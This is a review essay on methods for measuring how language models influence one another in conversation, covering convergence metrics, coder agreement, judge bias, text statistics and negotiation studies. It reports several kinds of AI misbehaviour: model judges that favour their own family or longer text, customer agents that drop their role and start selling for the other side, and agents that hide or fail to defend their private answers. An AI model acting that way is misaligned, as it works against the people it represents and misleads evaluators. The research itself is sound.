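In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) tested whether speakers adopt each other's grammar, using a baseline that requires no extra runs. They assigned 17 speaking styles to copies of GPT-4o, paired each style with every other, and did the same with Llama 3 8B. Every conversation was about what makes a day a good day. After dropping conversations that got stuck in loops, they had 124 for GPT-4o and 135 for Llama.

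Kandra and colleagues used a parser to break each sentence into grammatical rules. "We gave the policeman a toy", for instance, uses a verb followed by two noun phrases. For each rule that a speaker used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether the partner had used it in the first half. They then checked the same thing for a random speaker from another conversation. If the real partner matches more often, the topic and the model's general habits can't fully explain the matching.

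The real partner did match more often. For GPT-4o the coefficient in a logistic regression was 0.198, so the odds of a match were about 22% higher for a rule of average frequency. In human telephone conversations it was 0.228, or 26%. Llama's coefficient is 0.505 in the table of results but 0.364 in the text, so its odds were either 66% or 44% higher. Both values are clearly above zero, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Conversations on the same topic can also differ, since one may turn to coffee and another to hiking, and both speakers will follow.

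In a second experiment, Kandra and colleagues ran 520 conversations between speakers assigned the same two styles and found that the speakers' grammar became steadily more similar. This is weaker evidence of influence, because both speakers were copies of one model and would also grow alike if each gradually returned to the model's normal style. Pairing one of the speakers with other partners would show whether its grammar moves towards the original partner's in particular.

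The same question arises with a much larger collection of discussions. In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) ran 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five different models agreed on a short thematic label for an online comment. Each model proposed a label, revised it over one to five rounds while reading summaries of the others' turns, then gave a final version. The labels grew more alike in wording. The estimated number of independent directions in which they varied also fell in groups of three and five, most sharply after the first exchange.

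More rounds of discussion had a modest effect compared with the choice of prompt. In groups of five, the average word overlap between final labels (where 1 is identical) was 0.05 to 0.09 higher after five rounds than after one. Across the five prompts used to request the label, the overlap after one round ranged from 0.28 to 0.62. Pairs didn't converge steadily. With the first prompt, their overlap was 0.77 after one round, 0.51 after two and 0.78 after four.

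Parfenova and colleagues measure influence by how similar a model's label is to another model's label from the previous round. But both models are labelling the same comment, so their labels would be similar even if neither had read the other's. The study's data may allow a better baseline, because there were 500 comments and 500 discussions for each combination of group size and length. If each comment appears once per combination, one could compare a model's label with its partner's label for the same comment in a different discussion. One could also have models revise their labels alone for the same number of rounds, to measure how much of the narrowing comes from revision itself.

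### A pull without any influence

Repeated self-play matters most for measures that use a self-play run as their starting point, such as Ko and Geiping's partnerward pull. This is (A′ − A)·(B − A) / |AB|², where A and B are the two self-play endpoints and A′ is the first model's endpoint in the mixed conversation. Its average is not zero even when the partner has no effect. What follows is reasoning from the formula, not a published finding.

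If the partner has no effect, A and A′ are independent draws from one distribution. Let *μ* be its mean and *σ*² its variance, meaning the average squared distance of an endpoint from *μ* when the tester reruns the same topic. B is independent of both and has mean *ν*. Multiplying out the numerator and taking the average of each term gives

*μ*·*ν* − *μ*·*μ* − *μ*·*ν* + (*μ*·*μ* + *σ*²) = *σ*²

The extra *σ*² appears because A occurs in both brackets, and A·A is larger on average than *μ*·*μ*. With a variance of 0.2 and a squared axis length of 1, the apparent pull is about 0.2.

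A small example shows how the average pull can be above zero even when the partner has no effect. Let B always be at (0.89, 0), and let A's model finish at (0, 0.45) or (0, −0.45) with equal probability, whoever it talks to. Suppose the self-play run ends at (0, 0.45). The line from there to B slopes downwards and has a squared length of about 1. If the mixed run ends at the same point, the pull is 0. If it ends at (0, −0.45), the downward movement is partly along that line, so the pull is 0.4. The average is therefore 0.2. The approximation works best when the noise spreads over many dimensions, because the length of the line then hardly varies between runs.

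Noisier models therefore look more malleable. The bias isn't always upwards, however. If the true pull is *p*, the squared distance between the two models' average endpoints is *D*², and the variances are *σ*² for A and *τ*² for B, the measured pull is about

(*pD*² + *σ*²) / (*D*² + *σ*² + *τ*²)

With *D*² = 0.6 and both variances at 0.2, a true pull of 0 appears as 0.2 and a true pull of 1 as 0.8.

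A second self-play run removes the false pull. The tester measures the movement from one run, A₁, and draws the axis from the other, A₂:

(A′ − A₁)·(B − A₂) / |A₂B|²

Without influence, A′ − A₁ averages zero whatever the axis is, so the whole expression averages zero. In the small example, the four equally likely combinations of A′ and A₁ give 0, 0.4, −0.4 and 0. Noise still lengthens the axis, which makes real pulls look too small. To correct this, the tester can also run B twice and divide by the average of (B₁ − A₁)·(B₂ − A₂), which equals *D*².

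Ko and Geiping's appendices give a self-play baseline for off-axis drift but none for the pull. Their confidence intervals don't make up for the missing baseline, because resampling topics that all have the same bias leaves the bias in place. Depending on the model, 98 to 100% of endpoints had a pull between 0 and 1, but this doesn't establish influence, since noise in many dimensions produces such values too.

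The published figures do allow a rough check. Each model's spread *W* across topics includes the noise between reruns, so it sets an upper limit on that noise. Dividing it by the average squared distance between two models' endpoints gives the largest pull that noise could produce, if the pull uses the same endpoints as the spread. These are the results for the five pairs that include Gemini Flash:

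| Partner | Largest false pull on the partner | Largest false pull on Gemini | Who dominated in the debates | Contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 0.67 | 0.13 | Gemini, by 0.16 | 39.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | Gemini, by 0.33 | −1.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 | 0.25 | GPT-4o mini, by 0.25 | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.43 | 0.10 | Haiku, by 0.48 | 36.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.42 | 0.22 | Qwen, by 0.40 | 17.2% |

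Gemini has the smallest spread, so noise would tend to make it look dominant in every pair, but it dominated only Nemotron and Grok. The result for Grok may be only noise, because Gemini and Grok came no closer together than in self-play. For Haiku, the bias probably works against the published finding. Haiku's endpoints vary a good deal, which should raise its apparent pull, yet its pull was the lowest of all. The finding that GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron are malleable is less secure, because they had the largest spreads of the seven models as well as the highest pulls.

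Pair contraction doesn't share this bias. Without influence, the distance between the two endpoints has the same distribution in mixed-play as in self-play, so contraction averages zero or slightly less. In 13 of the 17 pairs, the confidence interval lies entirely above zero, which is good evidence that partners matter. But some of that effect may only reflect a shared subject, because the two mixed-play endpoints come from one conversation and the two self-play endpoints from different ones. If a debate on uniforms turns to their cost, both final messages will be about cost. Comparing A's last message in one mixed run with B's last message in another run of the same pair would show how much of the contraction remains without a shared conversation.

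## Whether transcripts can be scored reliably

Every comparison between runs depends on a procedure that turns transcripts into numbers. If writing style affects the scores, or the procedure works better on one model's messages than on another's, adding more runs won't correct the results.

| Method | What it can miss | What it can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| A person labels messages | Rare behaviour, because people can read only a small sample | Nothing in the conversation |
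| A model labels messages | Errors that several models share | Comparisons between speakers, if it reads one style better than another |
| Text statistics | Meaning, since a claim and its denial use nearly the same words | Comparisons between texts of different lengths |
| Questions to the speakers | Habits that the answers don't mention | The conversation itself, if the questions stay in its record |

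A text statistic gives the same number every time it is computed on the same transcript, though it may be the wrong thing to measure. Coders may not label a message the same way every time, so testers usually have two coders label the same messages.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two coders read 100 messages and decide whether each contains a remark about the conversation itself.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
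|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 messages, but two coders who labelled at random would also agree fairly often. At these rates, both would say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of messages and no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5%, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa applies the correction that Bricknell used for a classifier:

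κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Kappa matters most when a label is rare. If two coders each apply a label to five messages in 100 but only one message gets it from both, they still agree on 92 messages, but kappa is 0.16. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern for a label that three model coders rarely applied. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who labelled errors in problem-solving agreed on 86.8% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.47.

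The tester also has to decide how to count the 15 disputed messages. Counting only the labels that both coders gave yields a rate of 20%, while counting those that either gave yields 35%. Both rates can be wrong. Suppose the true rate is 30%, and each coder independently finds 80% of the real cases and wrongly labels 5% of the other messages. Requiring both coders to agree would then give a rate of 19%, and accepting a label from either would give 36%. It is therefore worth checking that a difference between models holds under both rules.

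A third option is the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each coder's error rates from the pattern of agreement. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) mentions it for cases with several coders. Two coders and one yes-or-no label don't provide enough information, because their agreement table has only three independent counts and the method has to estimate five unknowns.

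### What one human coder found

El Kandoussi's two model coders were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A person then coded a random sample of 609 messages. These are the kappas:

| Label | Gemini and Claude | Gemini and the person |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Response to the failed member | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Meta-commentary | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Technical detail | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Leading | 0.71 | 0.80 |
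| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Gemini matched the person about as well as it matched Claude, or better, on small talk, technical detail, leading and agreement, which have fairly concrete definitions. On the other two labels, the models matched each other much more than Gemini matched the person. The models may interpret these labels differently from people, but with only one human coder, there is no way to tell whether a second person would have agreed with the models. The person also marked only behaviours that were present, so an overlooked behaviour looks the same as an absent one. The comparison covers Gemini's labels, whereas the results use the labels that Gemini and Claude share.

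The check was still useful because it showed that the models had wrongly labelled some messages addressed to everyone as responses to the failed member. Agreement between the models could not have revealed this error, because a shared mistake counts as agreement. El Kandoussi then removed these labels from all the coders' files with a fixed rule, and the kappas in the table come from the corrected data. The same 609 messages were used to find the error and to check the correction, so a fresh sample would show whether other errors remain. The comparisons of behaviour profiles don't use this label, so the error doesn't affect them.

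A good overall kappa can hide errors that differ between speakers. If two models each comment on the conversation in 20% of their messages, but the coder finds 90% of one model's comments and 60% of the other's, the measured rates will be 18% and 12%. Reporting kappa separately for each speaker would help expose these errors.

### When model coders match people

How well a model codes a transcript depends heavily on the label. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), three model coders labelled educational dialogue with kappas of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.89 between people, though the model figures come from the best of several versions of each coder's instructions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) labelled what happens to a model's claim after a user disputes it, which is closer to the labels used in conversation tests. Kappa was 0.52 between model and person and 0.54 between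 two people. When people disagree that much, defining the label better would help more than finding a better coder.

A label can also be reliable on one kind of text and unreliable on another. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used researchers' descriptions of AI agents to develop a list of behaviours, such as planning and reasoning. When a model and a person both coded 20 new descriptions, their kappa for the broadest categories was 0.74. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applied categories with the same names to records of what agents did. Kappa on these records was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, and the model found both about twice as often as the person did. Both samples are small (the second has 56 steps from eight records), but coders should still practise on the kind of text they will later label.

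*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) points out that when a model and a person disagree about a text, either may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. It therefore examines whether the texts that people disagree about also produce disagreement among models.

Comparisons between models and people also have to use the same standard. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for invented facts in conversations between models. The experts' kappa with one another was only 0.40, while a model's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.71. This doesn't mean the model was better than an expert, because a majority verdict is steadier than any single reader's. A fair comparison would also measure each expert's kappa with the majority of the others.

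*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) had five people and a model look for ten narrow behaviours in 1,080 turns. It compared each person with the others, and found that the model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. However, it measured agreement by correlating the numbers of behaviours found, so two coders could score well while picking different turns.

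### When the judge grades the whole conversation

The results are much worse for overall grades of casual group chats. In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, a study from the ACL computational linguistics conference, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) created 12-turn chats between three personas on ten topics, from embarrassing stories to planning a heist. In the main set, one model wrote all three parts. At each turn, a language model picked the next speaker. The writing model then received that speaker's persona and the last five messages, with a request for at most 20 words. If its message was too similar to the speaker's own recent ones in embedding space, it had to try again, up to five times.

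Eight graduate students and three model judges compared the chats in pairs for naturalness, engagement and overall preference. All of them could choose a tie. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and their instructions warned them not to favour longer messages. This is how often each writing model won on overall preference:

| Writing model | People | Llama 3.3 judge | Gemini 3 Flash judge | GPT-5.2 judge | Tokens per message |
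|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% | 22 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% | 23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% | 21 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% | 18 |

Samanta and colleagues stress that people preferred GPT-5.1 less than half the time. But people chose a tie in about 21% of comparisons, and the judges almost never did. Since a tie counts as a win for neither side, the average win rate is 39% with people and 50% with the judges. GPT-5.1's 44% with people is therefore above average, and would be roughly 55% if ties counted as half a win, which is still far below its win rate with the judges.

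For overall preference, kappa was 0.29 between people, 0.11 to 0.18 between people and judges, and 0.68 between judges. Samanta and colleagues call the agreement between people and judges near-random because the raw rate, 46 to 49%, is no better than a coin toss. But people sometimes chose a tie, and a judge that never does would agree with them only about 39% of the time by guessing. The published figures imply that when people preferred one of the chats, the judges picked the same one about 60% of the time. This is better than guessing, but far too low for the judges to replace people.

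The gap between 0.29 and 0.18 is also less certain than it looks. The study gives the number of comparisons as both 150 and 319. Six writing models form 15 pairs, so ten topics give 150 distinct pairs of chats. The 319 may be the number of individual human ratings. With 150 pairs, a kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.07, but the much higher agreement among the judges can't be due to chance.

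To find out what the judges were responding to, Samanta and colleagues replaced one of three Llama speakers with GPT-5.1. On all ten topics, both judges used in this test (Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) preferred the mixed chat to the one with only Llama, and the one with only GPT-5.1 to the mixed chat. People had no clear preference in either comparison, but the percentages suggest there were only 24 human ratings for the first and 21 for the second.

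In one test, Samanta and colleagues shuffled the messages in GPT-5.1's chats, so that replies no longer followed the messages they answered. Two judges then compared these with Qwen's chats in their original order. Both chose the shuffled chat on all ten topics.

This shows that a shuffled conversation can beat a coherent one if the judge likes its style, but it doesn't show that the judges ignored order completely. People and nearly all the judges rated Qwen the weakest writer, so the shuffled chats may have lost some points and still won. Comparing each GPT-5.1 chat with its own shuffled version, which wasn't done, would test whether order affected the scores. Human ratings of the shuffled chats would also help, because shuffling may do less damage to messages of about 20 words on a casual topic than to a long argument.

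Longer messages are one likely reason for the judges' preferences. Across the six writing models, average message length accounts for 51 to 94% of the variation in win rate, depending on the judge. With only six models, though, length is hard to separate from other features of a model's style.

### Why narrow labels are a different case

Because "better" has no fixed definition, a judge asked to pick the better of two conversations can choose the longer or more polished one. A coder's decision about whether a message names two technologies can be checked against the message's words. Samanta and colleagues' results therefore cast doubt directly on overall quality grades, but only indirectly on labels like El Kandoussi's.

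The same two manipulations could test labels:

- Shuffle the messages and code them again. "Names two technologies" should stay the same, while "gives in to a peer" should mostly disappear, because it depends on what came before. If it doesn't, the coder is reacting to phrases such as "good point" and ignoring the exchange.
- Have a model rewrite each message in another model's style, and have people confirm that the behaviour is still there. If the same instruction counts as leading in GPT's style but not in Llama's, the coder has the same weakness as the judges.

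Having several speakers doesn't by itself make scoring impossible. *MP-Bench* (2026) tested whether a voice agent behaved appropriately in group discussions, and a model's judgments agreed with the majority of three people at a kappa of 0.65. Grades for whole dialogues can also work in other settings. For conversations about programming tasks, *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) reports kappas between a model and people of 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. Those kappas come from a three-point scale that gives partial credit for near misses, so they aren't directly comparable with Samanta and colleagues' figures.

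### Coders from a speaker's own family

Using narrow criteria doesn't fully prevent a model judge from favouring output from its own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had models check yes-or-no criteria that a program could also verify, such as whether a text contains no commas. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed answers that had failed, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

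On simple instructions, the ratios for 12 judges ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. On programming tests, most were above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's ratio compares two small error rates, since 97% of its verdicts there were correct, but the bias also appeared in most groups of tests of similar difficulty. The bias was weaker when judges scored separate criteria than when they compared two answers directly. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced it further but did not remove it. On medical conversations, the bias was stronger for criteria that describe a fault, which suggests that labels such as flattery may be prone to it.

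Measuring family bias takes care because a family's answers may really be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from those families. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54%, so about 8 points are specific to the Qwen judge. Comparing the 62% with the 46% that the Qwen judge gave other families' answers on average would put the bias at 16 points, because it ignores the other judges' support for Qwen. Measured against the other families' judges, all four families had a positive bias, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, and accounting for this shrank the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't establish the cause.

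In Samanta and colleagues' study, which attributes a clear self-preference to GPT-5.2, the same comparison shows that most of GPT-5.1's advantage came from a preference all three judges shared. The GPT-5.2 judge gave GPT-5.1 a win rate only 9 points above the average of the other two judges. The equivalent gap was 29 points for the Gemini judge scoring Gemini 3 Pro and 6 points for the Llama judge scoring Llama. However, GPT-5.1's win rate was already so close to 100% that there was little room for a larger gap.

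In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. Self-preference was about the same with or without written criteria. *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost no self-preference in some older Claude models and negative self-preference in Llama 3 8B. A tester therefore can't assume that all coders are biased to the same degree or in the same direction.

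El Kandoussi avoided the most obvious form of this problem because none of the working speakers came from Google or Anthropic. But in Ko and Geiping's debates, the model that scored traits came from the same developer as two of the speakers. This probably doesn't explain their main trait result, which concerned Claude Haiku.

Choosing coders from other model families doesn't make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used to discount similar messages within a run, nine such judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes, and two would be equivalent to about 1.4. Even when all nine agreed, they differed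 from the human majority 9% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method hardly helped, since it assumes that coders err independently. These numbers may not carry over to labels for conversations, but El Kandoussi's messages to everyone are an example of the same problem.

### A score made only of text statistics

Text statistics avoid coders altogether. The CORE score of Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, presented at the EACL conference, combines three of them in a single number between 0 and 1:

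CORE = (*H* / log *K*) × (1 − *R*)ᵅ × (1 − *S*)ᵝ

*H* measures how evenly the dialogue spreads over clusters of similar content. It is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each cluster's share of the dialogue, and dividing it by the logarithm of the maximum number of clusters, *K*, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. *R* is the share of short word sequences that occur more than once, and *S* is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of consecutive messages. A high score requires varied content, little repeated wording and consecutive messages that differ from each other.

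The exponents come from two regularities of word use. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rankᵅ, so a larger *α* means a few words make up more of the text. Under Heaps' law, the number of different words in a text of *n* words grows like *n*ᵝ.

Pandey and colleagues estimate both exponents from the dialogues they are scoring, which makes the scores harder to compare. Suppose two sets of dialogues both have a normalised cluster spread of 0.8, *R* = 0.3, *S* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.6. If *α* is 2.0 in one and 1.7 in the other, their scores are 0.26 and 0.29, although the sets match on all three measures of variety and repetition. Using the same exponents for every set would avoid this.

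The experiment paired eight small open models in every ordered combination, including each model with itself. Each of the 64 pairs held 30 ten-turn dialogues in each of three conditions, for a total of 5,760 dialogues.

| Condition | Opening instruction | Mean CORE | *α* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Solve a puzzle together | 0.163 | 2.03 | 0.604 |
| Competitive | Outwit an opponent in a negotiation | 0.155 | 1.97 | 0.600 |
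| Neutral | Have a casual conversation | 0.247 | 1.90 | 0.637 |

Pandey and colleagues conclude that cooperation expands vocabulary while increasing repetition. The claim about vocabulary doesn't follow from their data, because the exponent for vocabulary growth was highest in casual conversation and the difference between cooperation and competition could easily be chance (*p* = 0.84). Each condition also had only one opening, so a difference between cooperating and chatting may just reflect the difference between puzzles and small talk. The instruction that mentions a puzzle doesn't supply one, and in one published dialogue, which scored 0.41, two models take turns announcing that they have decoded an imaginary grid.

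CORE detects loops well. Two base models that kept offering each other "a great deal" scored 0.004. In casual self-play, the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma scored 0.07 to 0.09, while the versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.28 to 0.45.

High scores are harder to interpret. The highest-scoring dialogue, at 0.87, begins with book recommendations and a goodbye. Then one speaker writes an instruction to compose a story about time travel, and the two tell the story together. The change of subject probably raised the score by adding variety, but most readers would consider it a breakdown of the conversation. Pandey and colleagues describe CORE as a measure of interaction quality but didn't compare it with human ratings. Calling it a measure of variety would be safer, and reporting its three parts separately would show whether a low score comes from repeated words or from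 a single subject.

### Asking the speakers

The speakers are another source of scores. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) tested model judges against participants' own reports of how successful a conversation had been. This makes sense for people, who may know things about the conversation that don't appear in the transcript. A model usually has only the transcript and its instructions, so its report may be just another reading of the same text.

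A tester can check whether a speaker's questionnaire answers reflect more than the transcript by giving a different model the same transcript and instructions and asking it to answer as the speaker would. If the answers match, the questionnaire measures what the text conveys about the speaker's position. If they differ consistently, the speaker's answers contain something the text doesn't convey, though this may just be a habit in how the speaker fills in questionnaires.

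The questions can also change what they measure, since a model that has just rated its support for a position at 4 out of 5 may argue more firmly for it in the next turn. Removing the question and answer from the conversation history before that turn prevents this.

The wording of a question can also distort scores, because Brockers and colleagues found that models tend to agree with whatever statement they receive. The tester can ask about both a statement and its opposite. If a model gives 4 to both "the town should close its main street to cars" and "the town should keep it open to cars", the second answer counts as a 2 on the first scale, and the balanced score is 3. The first question alone would have made the model look like a supporter of closing the street. Assigned roles need a similar check, because a model told to defend a view may report that view whatever happened in the debate.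 Asking a second copy without the role instructions would show how much of the answer depends on them.

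## Whether conversations show anything that single answers miss

Testing models in conversation is expensive. The negotiations in *Echoing*, the study of models that take on their partner's role, needed over 250,000 model calls for just over 2,500 conversations. Each conversation took about 100 calls because the models also looked up prices and recorded offers between messages. For the price of one conversation, a tester could collect roughly 100 single answers. The expense is justified if conversations expose failures that single answers miss, or if they predict what models do elsewhere.

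### Customers who start selling

Shekkizhar and colleagues gave two models opposing interests. In hotel booking, the customer's agent had a budget of $150 a night and gained a point for every dollar it saved. The hotel's agent gained a tenth of a point for every dollar of profit. Neither agent could see the other's scoring rules, tools or reasoning. The other domains were car sales, supply-chain purchasing and a medical consultation, which involved no price. The study paired 22 versions of the customer, counting each reasoning setting separately, with three of the seller, for a total of 66 configurations.

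When a hotel quoted $160 a night with late checkout, one echoing customer answered "I've saved that offer for you" and asked whether it could help with anything else. Another, which was supposed to buy battery cells, wrote a formal proposal to sell 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

| Customer model | Echoing in the three sales domains | Echoing in the medical consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (range for Flash and Pro) |
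| GPT-4o | 17–58% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | None |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |

The average rate of echoing in the sales domains ranged from 5% to 70% across models. Reasoning models averaged 32.8%, compared with 37.7% for models without reasoning, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Telling the model playing the customer that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's success didn't eliminate echoing either.

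About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in these conversations, so they can't say whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail. But a score for task completion counts all of these conversations as successes, so it misses all the echoing they found.

Whether echoing harmed the customer is less clear. In one published car sale, the dealer asked for $35,500 plus $500 for a backup camera. The buyer began talking like a dealer and offered to "include" the camera at $35,000. The real dealer accepted, so the buyer paid $1,000 less than the asking price. In one hotel booking, the customer started talking like the hotel and welcoming the guest only after the hotel had confirmed the room. Echoing may often start after the deal is settled, since it began, on average, only two turns before these conversations ended (turn 7.6 of 9.6).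 The paper doesn't compare customers' scores with and without echoing, which would show how much it matters.

GPT-4o labelled the transcripts, and people checked a sample split evenly between positive and negative labels. The paper reports a sample of 150 conversations, but its agreement rates exactly match a sample of 90. If the sample was 90, people confirmed 39 of the 45 positive labels and found echoing in 2 of the 45 conversations labelled negative. If those error rates held everywhere, a measured rate of 70% would mean a true rate of about 62%, and 5% would mean about 9%. Errors of that size could not explain the gap between Gemini Flash and GPT-5, but they could explain small differences among the low scorers. The measured rate also depends on the judge, since on another sample GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations and three other judges found it in 38 to 46%.

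The most effective remedy was a structured response. Each message had to have one field stating the speaker's role and another containing the text, and the software passed on only the text. Echoing fell to an average of 9%, but that average covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The Gemini models, which included the worst case, didn't support the format together with tools, so the 9% isn't comparable to the 70%.

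The paper's abstract states that single-agent performance cannot predict such failures, but the study has no single-agent test that could show this and no comparison with a human partner. Message format could instead explain the failures, since Luo and Laban eliminated echoing by changing the labels on earlier messages. In the hotel task, one customer agent also wrote in its reasoning about giving details "back to the user", although only the hotel agent would read its message.

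Researchers could use less compute by cutting transcripts just before echoing usually starts and asking the customer model for the next message 100 times. The 100 replies would take about as much compute as one full negotiation. If the model echoes as often in these replies as in live runs, single replies to a fixed history are enough to detect the problem.

### Does the course of a debate add to its result?

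Pitre and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, asked whether we can learn more from how agents reach a result in a debate than from the result itself. Their agents played either political figures or stakeholders in city planning, rated their stance from −2 to +2, and debated for up to five rounds.

Besides engagement, they defined three measures. Responsiveness records moves towards the other agents' previous average. Influence asymmetry is high when everyone moves towards the same agent. Both use the same weighting by reasoning quality as engagement, and both would also count agents that were drifting the same way on their own. The last measure, balance, is

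(1 − *C*ₘₐₓ/*C*) × (1 − *V*/(*T* − 2))

where *C* is the fall in the spread of stances from the first round to the last, *C*ₘₐₓ the largest fall in one round, *V* the number of times the spread switches between falling and rising, and *T* the number of rounds. It is meant to reward gradual agreement. If the spread falls evenly from 1.2 to 0 over five rounds, balance is 1 − 0.3/1.2 = 0.75, the most that a steadily narrowing debate of that length can get. But suppose the spread goes 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8. Then *C* is −0.3, *C*ₘₐₓ is 0.1 and *V* is 1, so balance is 1.33 × 0.67 = 0.89. As published, the formula can give a debate that drives its speakers apart a higher score than the smoothest possible agreement.

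To check the measures, Pitre and colleagues first told agents to misbehave. Engagement fell by 81% when agents refused to change position, and the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83% when one agent dominated. They then had three people judge which debate was better in each of 60 pairs per subject, and took the majority choice. The table shows how often people preferred the debate with the higher score. The ranges cover three models and a mixed group.

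| Signal | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 49–53% | 48–52% |
| Whether the agents reached consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% |
| Model judge | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Average of the four process measures | 72–75% | 70–74% |

With 60 pairs, each rate has a standard error of about 6 points, but the process measures came out ahead of the judge in all eight comparisons. However, the people were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are nearly the same qualities the measures cover. The result therefore shows that the formulas roughly measure what they are named for, but not that readers who had never seen the list would care about the same things.

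Pitre and colleagues also used 100 exam questions with known answers. The average process score correlated with correctness at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the model judge. When most agents started with a wrong answer, debates with high process scores ended with the right one 74% of the time, compared with 40% for those with low scores. Part of this gap follows from how the score is defined, because a group can't recover from a wrong majority unless an agent switches answers, and both engagement and responsiveness count switches. The study also doesn't report how one model would do on these questions alone, so it supports reading the whole debate if one has been run, but doesn't show that running one improves the answers.

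### Opinions stated alone and in company

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) directly compared single answers with conversation in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* They gave small open models American personas and asked each agent alone to rate its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. The nine statements ranged from the usefulness of taxes to whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi. The researchers also asked each agent nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others could sway it. Then they paired the agents for conversations, and another small model rated how much each pair agreed at the end, from 1 to 5.

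The agents' stated preferences predicted which pairs would agree more, but not by how much. With Qwen 2.5 7B, pairs that had given the same answer ended with an agreement score of about 4.2, while pairs at opposite extremes ended at about 3.6. Fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Pairs in which both agents strongly disliked something scored 0.62 points lower than pairs in which both strongly liked it. All seven models tested showed the basic link between preference and agreement but failed the tests for symmetry.

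Mooney and colleagues estimate that opposed pairs should have scored 1.8, assuming that opponents disagree as strongly as allies agree. That may not be true even of people, who often look for common ground in a polite conversation. No human pairs held the same conversations, so the size of the "suppressed" disagreement is uncertain. But a tester who had only the single answers would have expected open disputes between these agents, and there were almost none. The conversations therefore revealed something that the direct question missed, although one opposing message and one reply might have revealed it as well.

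Conversations can also mislead. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), a few agents kept asserting a false claim while the researchers privately asked every agent for its answer in each round. Agents that still gave the right answer privately often didn't defend it in the conversation, and those that no longer gave it rarely said they had changed their answer. The transcript alone would have hidden both patterns. Asking single questions during a conversation therefore provides information that neither method provides alone.

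*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger control. Groups of 25 agents, all copies of one small open model with different personas, discussed a contested topic for ten rounds. In a solo run, the same agents started from the same first messages, but each then saw only its own earlier text. Even without contact, the solo agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions on average. Groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 group runs, every agent that still took a side took the same one.

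Conversation therefore had an effect of its own. However, the 108 comparisons cover only 36 separate cases, because each solo run is compared with runs on three different networks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it first appears. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), the two methods err in opposite directions on hard moral questions, with lone models leaning towards "acceptable" and groups towards "unacceptable".

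### Belief surveys after sixty messages

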